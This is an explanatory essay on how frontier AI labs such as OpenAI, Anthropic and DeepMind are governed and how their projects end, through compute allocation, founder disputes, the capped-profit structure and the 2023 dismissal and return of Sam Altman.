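# Leadership stability and project discontinuation at frontier AI labs

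## How an AI lab's direction is set and how projects end

A frontier lab is a company or company division that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI division are the best-known examples. These labs have often lost founders and senior researchers, dissolved teams and dropped research programmes, while raising very large sums from investors. Leadership stability is how long the people who set a lab's direction stay in their posts. Project discontinuation is the end of a research programme or product, whether or not the lab announces it.

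Leadership changes and discontinued projects matter outside the companies because several labs have made public commitments, especially on safety research, that depend on particular people and teams. If those people leave or those teams lose their resources, a commitment can lapse without anyone withdrawing it.

### Who can change a lab's direction

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the ordinary rules for them. A board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do, and it normally hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. They must also approve fundamental acts such as changes to the company's charter, as the law textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* sets out.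 However, they cannot order the company to fund or drop a project, and a court will not readily do so for them. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, describes a policy of deference to directors who act loyally and carefully.

Several labs have altered this chain. One way is to put a charity in control of the for-profit company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Yet the Foundation held only 26% of the shares when this arrangement took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%, so the owners of about three quarters of the company do not choose its board. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, said in its *November update*, however, that the nonprofit's right to appoint directors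 is exclusive but its right to dismiss them is shared. It also noted that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. In practice, directors may put the mission ahead of profit but face little pressure to do so, because the duty is hard to enforce. Under the public-benefit chapter of the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.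 At the $852 billion valuation that CTech reported in *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion. A stock-market listing would therefore let many more shareholders sue, but still not the public that the mission is supposed to benefit.

Founders can keep control through share classes, which are groups of shares with different rights. A company may sell shares with one vote each, or none, to the public, while its founders keep a class that outvotes everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's founders are to hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single share. A charter can also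 let only one class elect certain directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause.

A lab can use that last device, or a nonprofit parent, to install what the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call mission guardians: directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above profit. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push for profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. They therefore expect future companies to adopt a removal clause, which lets a large majority of votes end or override the guardians' power. Their evidence that guardians may do too much comes from only two companies, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

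Funders and cloud suppliers can influence a lab without voting rights, because a lab that runs at a loss and rents its processors depends on both. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, drew on a leaked financial statement to put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, a major shareholder that was also OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud computing, hold Anthropic shares without general voting rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, more than five times the $141 billion the company had raised. Contracts of that size limit a lab's choices for years, because it must find revenue or new investors to pay for them.

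Employees have no formal say in a lab's direction, but they can leave, and much of the lab's value is in what they know. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, about 700 of 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision.

Staff also hold shares, which they cannot easily sell while the company is private. One way to sell them is through a tender offer, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes as a broad offer to buy a company's securities at a fixed price for a limited time. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, CTech reported. The prospect of such a sale gives employees a reason to stay and to protect the share price, but they have less financial reason to stay once they have sold.

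### Why compute allocation matters more than the organisation chart

Researchers test ideas about large AI models by training and running models, which takes large numbers of specialised processors. Compute allocation, the division of a lab's processors among its teams, therefore largely determines what research can happen. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman told Tae Kim that what people on each team can get done depends directly on their share of compute, and that allocation causes OpenAI's most intense internal conversations.

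*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, a team with a new project could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Senior managers routinely refused such requests from Superalignment, a team formed in 2023 to study the control of AI systems more intelligent than people, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team remained formally intact, with two prominent leaders, about 25 members by the end, and a public promise of a fifth of the compute the company had then secured, but it could not carry out its more ambitious experiments.

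A vice-president of research or a chief scientist can end a programme without a board resolution by declining a request, and outsiders see nothing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to get projects started. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the suggestion that long-term work was losing out and said that foundational research received most of the company's compute. Both accounts can be true, because a lab can spend most of its compute on research and still refuse a particular researcher, and "foundational" can cover the next version of the main model as well as a speculative alternative to it.

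### Three ways a project ends

A lab can close a project by stopping the work, absorb it by moving its people or technology into other teams, or starve it by keeping its name while letting its staff and compute dwindle. Writers on project management make similar distinctions. O'Reilly's *Types of Project Termination* lists four main forms. The first, "termination by extinction", covers projects that stop because they succeeded as well as projects that failed. A closure alone therefore does not show that a project failed or that the lab lost interest.

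One project can be starved, then partly absorbed, and finally closed. For example, a hypothetical lab has a team of 40 people who train models to control robots. In January the team has 6% of the lab's processors. The starvation begins in April, when the leadership cuts this share to 2% to free capacity for a chatbot, and then turns down every request for more. The team keeps its name and its page on the company's website, but its large experiments stop. By October, 14 people have resigned, including the team's leader, and the lab has replaced none of them. In November the lab absorbs part of the project by transferring 20 of the remaining 26 people to the chatbot group, which also takes over the robot team's simulation software. The last six keep working on robots until the following March, when the lab stops the work and announces that it has closed its robotics programme.

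The announcement comes eleven months after the decision that mattered. Absorption is the hardest of the three for an outsider to judge, because a team that has "joined" another may have been given higher priority or effectively shut down. Which one happened depends on how many of its people still do the old work a year later, and with how much compute.

### Why timing is weak evidence of cause

In the story as told, a cut in compute drove the robot team's leader to resign in the autumn, and the lab closed the programme in the spring. A newspaper reader who knew only about the resignation and the closure would naturally infer that the project ended because it lost its leader.

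Other sequences of events would leave almost the same public record. The leader might have decided in March to leave for private reasons and told colleagues, and executives might then have cut the budget because nobody remained to defend it. Or a rival might have released a much better chatbot in March, prompting the lab's executives to move processors to their own chatbot and the leader to look for a job elsewhere. In that case, neither the departure nor the cut would have caused the other.

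The same difficulty arises in real cases, such as that of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble in getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when its co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. In this account, his departure caused a cut because the team lost the only member with the standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence at most made it worse. Dated allocation records could resolve the dispute by showing when the shortage began, but OpenAI has not published them.

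The American Bazaar reported that in a later dispute at OpenAI, a research leader's requests ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought the company's existing approach was more promising. According to the same article, the departures came after a "code red" that Altman declared in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on key tests. A refusal of compute in those months could reflect a scientific judgement, competitive pressure, or a scientific judgement influenced by competitive pressure.

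Coincidence is also a problem, because departures are so common. Suppose that a lab loses twelve senior people a year at random times and closes one project. The chance that at least one departure falls within 30 days of the closure, before or after, is 1 − e^(−12 × 60/365), or about 86%. A headline that pairs "executive leaves" with "project ends" is therefore almost no evidence that the two are connected. If only the project's own leader counts, and such leaders leave on average once every three years, the chance of a coincidental match falls to about 5%. Such a match does suggest a connection, but not which event caused the other. The most useful cases for determining that are teams that lost a leader but kept their processors, and teams that lost their processors while the leader stayed.

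### What each kind of source can show

Court testimony is the best source for who knew what, and when. Witnesses speak under oath, and opposing lawyers can confront them with their own messages. But lawyers ask what helps their client, and witnesses describe events from years earlier in which they often have money at stake. Drew reported in *Greg Brockman's Rough Day* that a lawyer for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who sued the company, questioned Brockman relentlessly about his financial interests in OpenAI and its business partners. Such an exchange establishes those interests, but readers must still infer what Brockman wanted for the company.

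Securities filings are good evidence of votes, contracts and sums of money, because a company that misstates them to investors risks legal liability. Even so, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, carries warnings that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Lawyers draft these documents to protect the company as well as to inform investors. Mowshowitz found most of the text repetitious and thought that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Not all filings are public. OpenAI submitted its listing papers confidentially in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

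Company posts are reliable for names, dates and the official reason, but they tend to present a loss as a plan. When several executives left OpenAI in August 2026, Brockman framed the departures as a change in corporate focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). His post credited one of the executives with leading the revenue organisation through "a formative period". That may be accurate, but a company would probably write the same about someone it had pushed out.

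Anonymous reports often include information that no company publishes, such as a refused request for processors. Sources have good reason to stay anonymous, and those who spoke to Kahn feared for their jobs or their shares. But people with a grievance are more likely to call a reporter, and readers cannot judge the credibility of a source they cannot identify. These accounts are more trustworthy about events that several people witnessed than about executives' motives. Repeated reports can also look like independent confirmation. The accounts of OpenAI's research disputes in The Irish Times, The American Bazaar and TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) all derive from a single Financial Times investigation, based on ten current and former employees, so they count as one piece of evidence.

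Resignation letters give the writer's own reason for leaving, but usually state it politely. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI vice-president of research, wrote in January 2026 that he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", which leaves open whether the obstacle was money, management or science. Some people leave to join or found a competitor, and leaving on principle helps them recruit. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested shares from anyone who criticised it, and staff who refused to sign could also lose their shares, so friendly farewells from that period are poor evidence that the writers left happy. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

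## 2015–2022: Early changes of course at OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its best-known founders were Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Brockman; and Sutskever, who came from Google. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at a very broad range of tasks. Their launch statement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). They thought "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's later lawsuit (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab with the same goal, in 2014.

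### A charity that needed billions

At its launch, OpenAI said its donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2025) later told a court that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of that total.

OpenAI's founders did not at first think they needed much more computing power. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that large clusters of processors helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Large clusters had previously only let researchers run many small experiments at once, but researchers had since learned to link hundreds of processors to run a single experiment. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

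OpenAI's researchers were training software to play Dota 2, a complex team video game, and each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores. In July 2017, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. A charity could raise that much, but he expected spending to grow exponentially every year and thought that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware, about 75 times what OpenAI's donors gave in five years.

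The judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI listed the founders' concern about capital among the undisputed facts, so it matters little here that OpenAI chose which emails to publish during the suit.

### The dispute over control in 2017

In 2017 Musk was planning a for-profit company, as were the co-founders he later accused of betraying a charity. Brockman reported on 13 July that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". In September Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

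One of Musk's court filings quoted him, from notes of a call, as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the same notes, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to a philanthropic endeavour that "is B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. OpenAI has roughly this arrangement today.

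The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk proposed to appoint four directors while the other three founders held three seats, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16 members. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave the same account under oath. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed his influence would fall. His co-founders were willing to concede much of what he wanted. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each.

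Altman's testimony made Musk's demands sound more extreme. He said Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the equity, DW reported, and had mused about passing control to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The 2017 emails are better evidence than a defendant's memory, and they alone show that Musk wanted a controlling position at the start.

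On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either leave and start something themselves or continue with a nonprofit, but that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI.

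Brockman's private journal became central to the trial because it appeared to contradict these assurances. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

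Musk's lawyers presented the entry as proof of a concealed plan. OpenAI says Brockman was considering Musk's demand that he and Sutskever show their commitment by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a period, and agreeing not to recruit colleagues if they left. In its account, Brockman was explaining why they should refuse, and they never accepted. The full entry shows that nothing was settled. In it, Brockman ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third. But the entry also shows that Brockman, who had sent Musk a warm assurance weeks earlier, knew an unqualified promise would mislead him. The judge found enough conflict in the evidence to let the case go to trial.

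Brockman's journal is also evidence of a private motive. In an entry that the judge dated to September 2017 and Local News Matters dated to August, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that he had paid nothing for a stake that is now worth close to $30 billion. OpenAI did need compute, and a for-profit company served both that need and Brockman's prospect of personal wealth, so the choice of structure is not evidence of which mattered more to him.

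After the talks failed, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it. The others declined. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and on 20 February he resigned from the board. OpenAI said publicly at the time that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work. That was a real issue, but OpenAI did not mention the half a year of argument about control.

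All of OpenAI's founders had been discussing a for-profit structure seven months before Musk left, so his exit did not cause the move to one, but it did remove the person whose terms had blocked it. OpenAI also lost its largest early donor, although Musk kept paying for its office space until September 2020.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 the founders created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment.

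TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which returns would be capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If the share came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. The judge's ruling gives the terms for Microsoft:

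| Investment | Amount | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investor (example) | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

The falling multiples fit Altman's 2021 remark, quoted in the forum comment *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was in "single digits now". However, the 2023 cap was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling in under four years, so it would restrain investors much less than a fixed cap.

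The nonprofit was also last to be paid. It would share in the residual returns only after the partnership reached the total cap, which OpenAI's representative testified was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would therefore have received money under the cap only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought this likely enough to plan for, and wrote that success would create orders of magnitude more value than the partnership owed its investors and staff.

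The nonprofit's control was supposed to protect the mission in the meantime. The partnership's first duty was to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. Investors signed documents accepting that they might lose some or all of their stake for the charter's sake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own shares in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman wrote that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. The directors without shares were mission guardians in Fried and Reiter's sense, with unusually strong formal powers.

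But the nonprofit kept little else. The judge found that it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the partnership. If the board wanted to overrule the company, it now had to govern researchers who worked for the partnership, held equity and depended on investors' money for their processors. In March 2018, when Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, already doubted that OpenAI's donors had meant to fund "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

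OpenAI said in March 2019 that its daily work would not change and that it would focus on developing technology instead of commercial products. In June 2020, it began selling access to its language model GPT-3.

### Why OpenAI dropped games and robotics

At the end of 2018, language was one of several programmes at OpenAI. In his December update to Musk, Altman listed the Dota 2 agents first, then a robot hand meant to solve a Rubik's cube. Language came third, with the hope of a model that could write short stories and hold a good conversation. Within two years, OpenAI had ended the Dota 2 and robotics programmes and built its business on language models.

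The Dota project ended after its system, OpenAI Five, defeated the game's world champions on 13 April 2019. OpenAI noted that earlier versions had beaten good professionals in private but lost to them in live matches. The system learned by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Brockman said in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. He called the match the system's final public event but expected other Dota projects. Altman had been more definite in his email, writing that after a last tournament OpenAI would regard this type of reinforcement learning as complete, and part of the team would return to the one-against-one game with a different method.

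The main scientific result of OpenAI's Dota 2 project made further work on the game less valuable. OpenAI's researchers had expected to need new algorithms, but *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) describes using existing techniques at far greater scale. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led robotics, made the same point in a 2021 Weights & Biases interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, and added that more of the effort had gone into Dota itself than was ideal. If scale was what mattered, OpenAI could apply it to more practical problems.

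OpenAI stopped its robotics research before the project had reached its goals. In October 2019 it showed a five-fingered hand that could unscramble a Rubik's cube in about 20% to 60% of attempts, after the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. Altman had planned to try two hands on two arms next. In October 2020 OpenAI decided to end the research and move the team to other projects, a spokesperson said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The public found out nine months later, when Zaremba mentioned it in an interview.

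Zaremba's reason was that OpenAI's methods advanced fastest where data was plentiful, and robots produced little. The team had hoped to generate its own data through simulation and reinforcement learning. By 2021 he believed that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large store of existing material, gave models "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply. A language model can pre-train by predicting the next word in text from the internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements existed. Video might have helped, but it required far more compute than text, and the resulting models might have been too large to control a robot in real time.

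Measurements from OpenAI's language researchers supported this view. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as the models grew. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the error was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. A model ten times larger therefore had about 16% less error. The gain was modest but predictable, so a lab could estimate what a larger model would achieve before training it. GPT-3, which followed a few months later with 175 billion parameters, could also perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, whereas a robot hand needed separate training for each skill.

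VentureBeat also suggested a commercial reason. Robotics is expensive, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and was turning GPT-3 into products. The timing fits, since OpenAI ended the robotics work a month after announcing that Microsoft would have an exclusive licence to GPT-3. But Zaremba's explanation is specific and includes an admission unflattering to OpenAI, that he still believed in the team's approach and would have continued at a company devoted to robots. The two reasons reinforced each other, because the method with the best technical prospects was also the easiest to sell.

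Zaremba disbanded his own team and stayed at OpenAI, so a leader's departure cannot explain this closure. OpenAI later reused proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm it had used for OpenAI Five, to train language models on people's ratings of their answers. The spokesperson named such training on human feedback among the approaches that had proved more productive than robotics.

OpenAI later returned to robotics. Its start-up fund backed the robot maker 1X in 2023, and in February 2024 OpenAI invested in another robot maker, Figure, and agreed to develop models with it. Figure ended the collaboration a year later. By then OpenAI was rebuilding its own robotics team, and in November 2024 it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware executive from Meta, to lead robotics and consumer devices. Zaremba had said in 2021 that strong video models would make robots much easier to train, and such models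 existed by 2024.

### The split that produced Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues. They included his sister Daniela Amodei, who managed safety and policy teams, and Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3. They founded Anthropic with Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others, and the company announced its first funding, $124 million, in May 2021. In its December announcement, OpenAI had thanked Amodei and said the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

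Reports at the time linked the split to Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. The Financial Times, in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (2021), cited two people who said that the group had disagreed with OpenAI's direction after the deal. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over the deal or because it opposed commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision with trusted colleagues than to argue with someone else's. He had told Fortune in 2023 that the founders all believed that models would keep improving with more compute, but that scale alone was not enough without work on safety.

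Amodei's version fits what Anthropic did next, since a group that objected to commerce itself would be unlikely to have founded a for-profit company that sells access to large language models. But he was also recruiting for a rival lab when he gave these interviews. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because someone can accept commercial products and still distrust the people who decide how fast to release them.

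Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei had all worked on the scaling-law paper, so when they left, OpenAI lost much of the group that had made the case for large language models. It continued the programme with its existing processors, its Microsoft contract and enough skilled researchers to release ChatGPT in November 2022. The language-model work grew despite the loss of several leaders, while the robotics work had stopped even though a leader stayed. Both outcomes followed the lab's technical and commercial priorities more closely than any one person's career.

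### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind had money from a large company but wanted the independence that OpenAI was gradually giving up. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the lab to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the lab's technology. Google never disclosed the board's members, and the founders soon looked for stronger protection.

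Business Insider's *Inside DeepMind's secret plot to break away from Google* (2021) describes the structures DeepMind's leaders considered. In 2017 they told staff that the lab would become a "global interest company", a term they had invented to express a duty to the whole world and which had no legal standing. Later they sought to become a company limited by guarantee, a British structure used by many charities that has members instead of shareholders. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have continued to fund the lab and received an exclusive licence to its technology. In return, Alphabet would have accepted limits on its use of the technology, including a ban on weapons and surveillance. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 in preparation, and the two sides discussed practical matters such as whether they would still share code.

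In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks about DeepMind's autonomy from Google were over, Parmy Olson reported the following month in the Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. According to her sources, the founders had argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. DeepMind would instead submit its work to a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

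Google had strong reasons to refuse. AI had become central to its products, and it would have kept paying for a lab it no longer owned. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have had to leave behind the company's technology and the processors their research required.

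OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit before they took investors' money, so Microsoft had to accept the nonprofit's control as a condition of investing. DeepMind's founders sold their shares to Google first, so they then needed its consent for every new protection. Two years after the talks over those protections ended, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

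## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, using the control over the for-profit company that the 2019 structure had given them. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. No court, regulator or shareholder vote had overruled them. Much of the detail emerged only in 2025 and 2026, when several participants testified in Musk's lawsuit.

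### The directors and their legal power

The nonprofit had six directors. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors needed one insider's vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever's gave them a majority of four to two.

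Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, traced how this small group came to control a company reportedly worth $80–90 billion. The nonprofit owned a company that, as general partner, ran the partnership in which employees and investors held stakes. Limited partners put in money but don't run a partnership. The same company also managed the operating business, which sat below the partnership and was 49% owned by Microsoft. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled all of these entities.

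Only the directors could elect or remove other directors, according to Fried and Reiter, and the board's legal duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no board seat and, as Confino (2023) wrote during the crisis, could not tell the directors what to do.

### What the directors heard about Altman

Some of the complaints dated from September 2022, when Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote a list of criticisms and apparently gave it to Altman. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) quoted her as writing that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn". Murati thought OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly, because managers were under constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also asked Altman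 to bring his concerns to her directly, so that she would not hear them from others.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In 2023 he discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots as evidence. He replied with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent a similar memo about Brockman.

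Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered dismissing Altman the right response (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using email that disappears after it is read. He feared a leak, and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

The independent directors also had complaints from their own dealings with Altman. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Field also lists allegations that Altman lied to the board or withheld information, including about OpenAI's safety processes and his ownership of its start-up fund. McCauley described three groups of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior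 staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Sutskever's memo was long, but most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had checked few of her claims. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That claim also came from Murati, and Sutskever said he had not thought to ask Brockman about it.

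The memo's most serious safety allegation was also secondhand. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before a safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had believed Murati completely, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This does not show that the allegations were false, but the directors were preparing to act on claims that a few phone calls could have tested. Making those calls would have risked exposing their plans.

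Relations within the board were also poor. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and Altman clashed with her over it. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he supported removing her, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

### From dismissal to return

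On Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, on a video call without Brockman. OpenAI's (2023) announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and included no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president and report to Murati. He quit the same afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

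Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It declared its support for Murati and the partnership that day, but privately pressed the board to take Altman back, Fried and Reiter found. Thrive Capital, another investor, also campaigned for his return. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

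OpenAI's senior managers told the directors in a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Kwon said that letting it die could not be the board's duty. One director, whom Sutskever identified as Toner, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

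The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but it did not happen. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's testimony, Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea.

By Sunday 19 November, Murati, whom the directors had appointed interim chief executive, had rehired Altman and told him that D'Angelo knew. That evening the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. They wrote to staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission, and that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not signing a statement, apparently this one.

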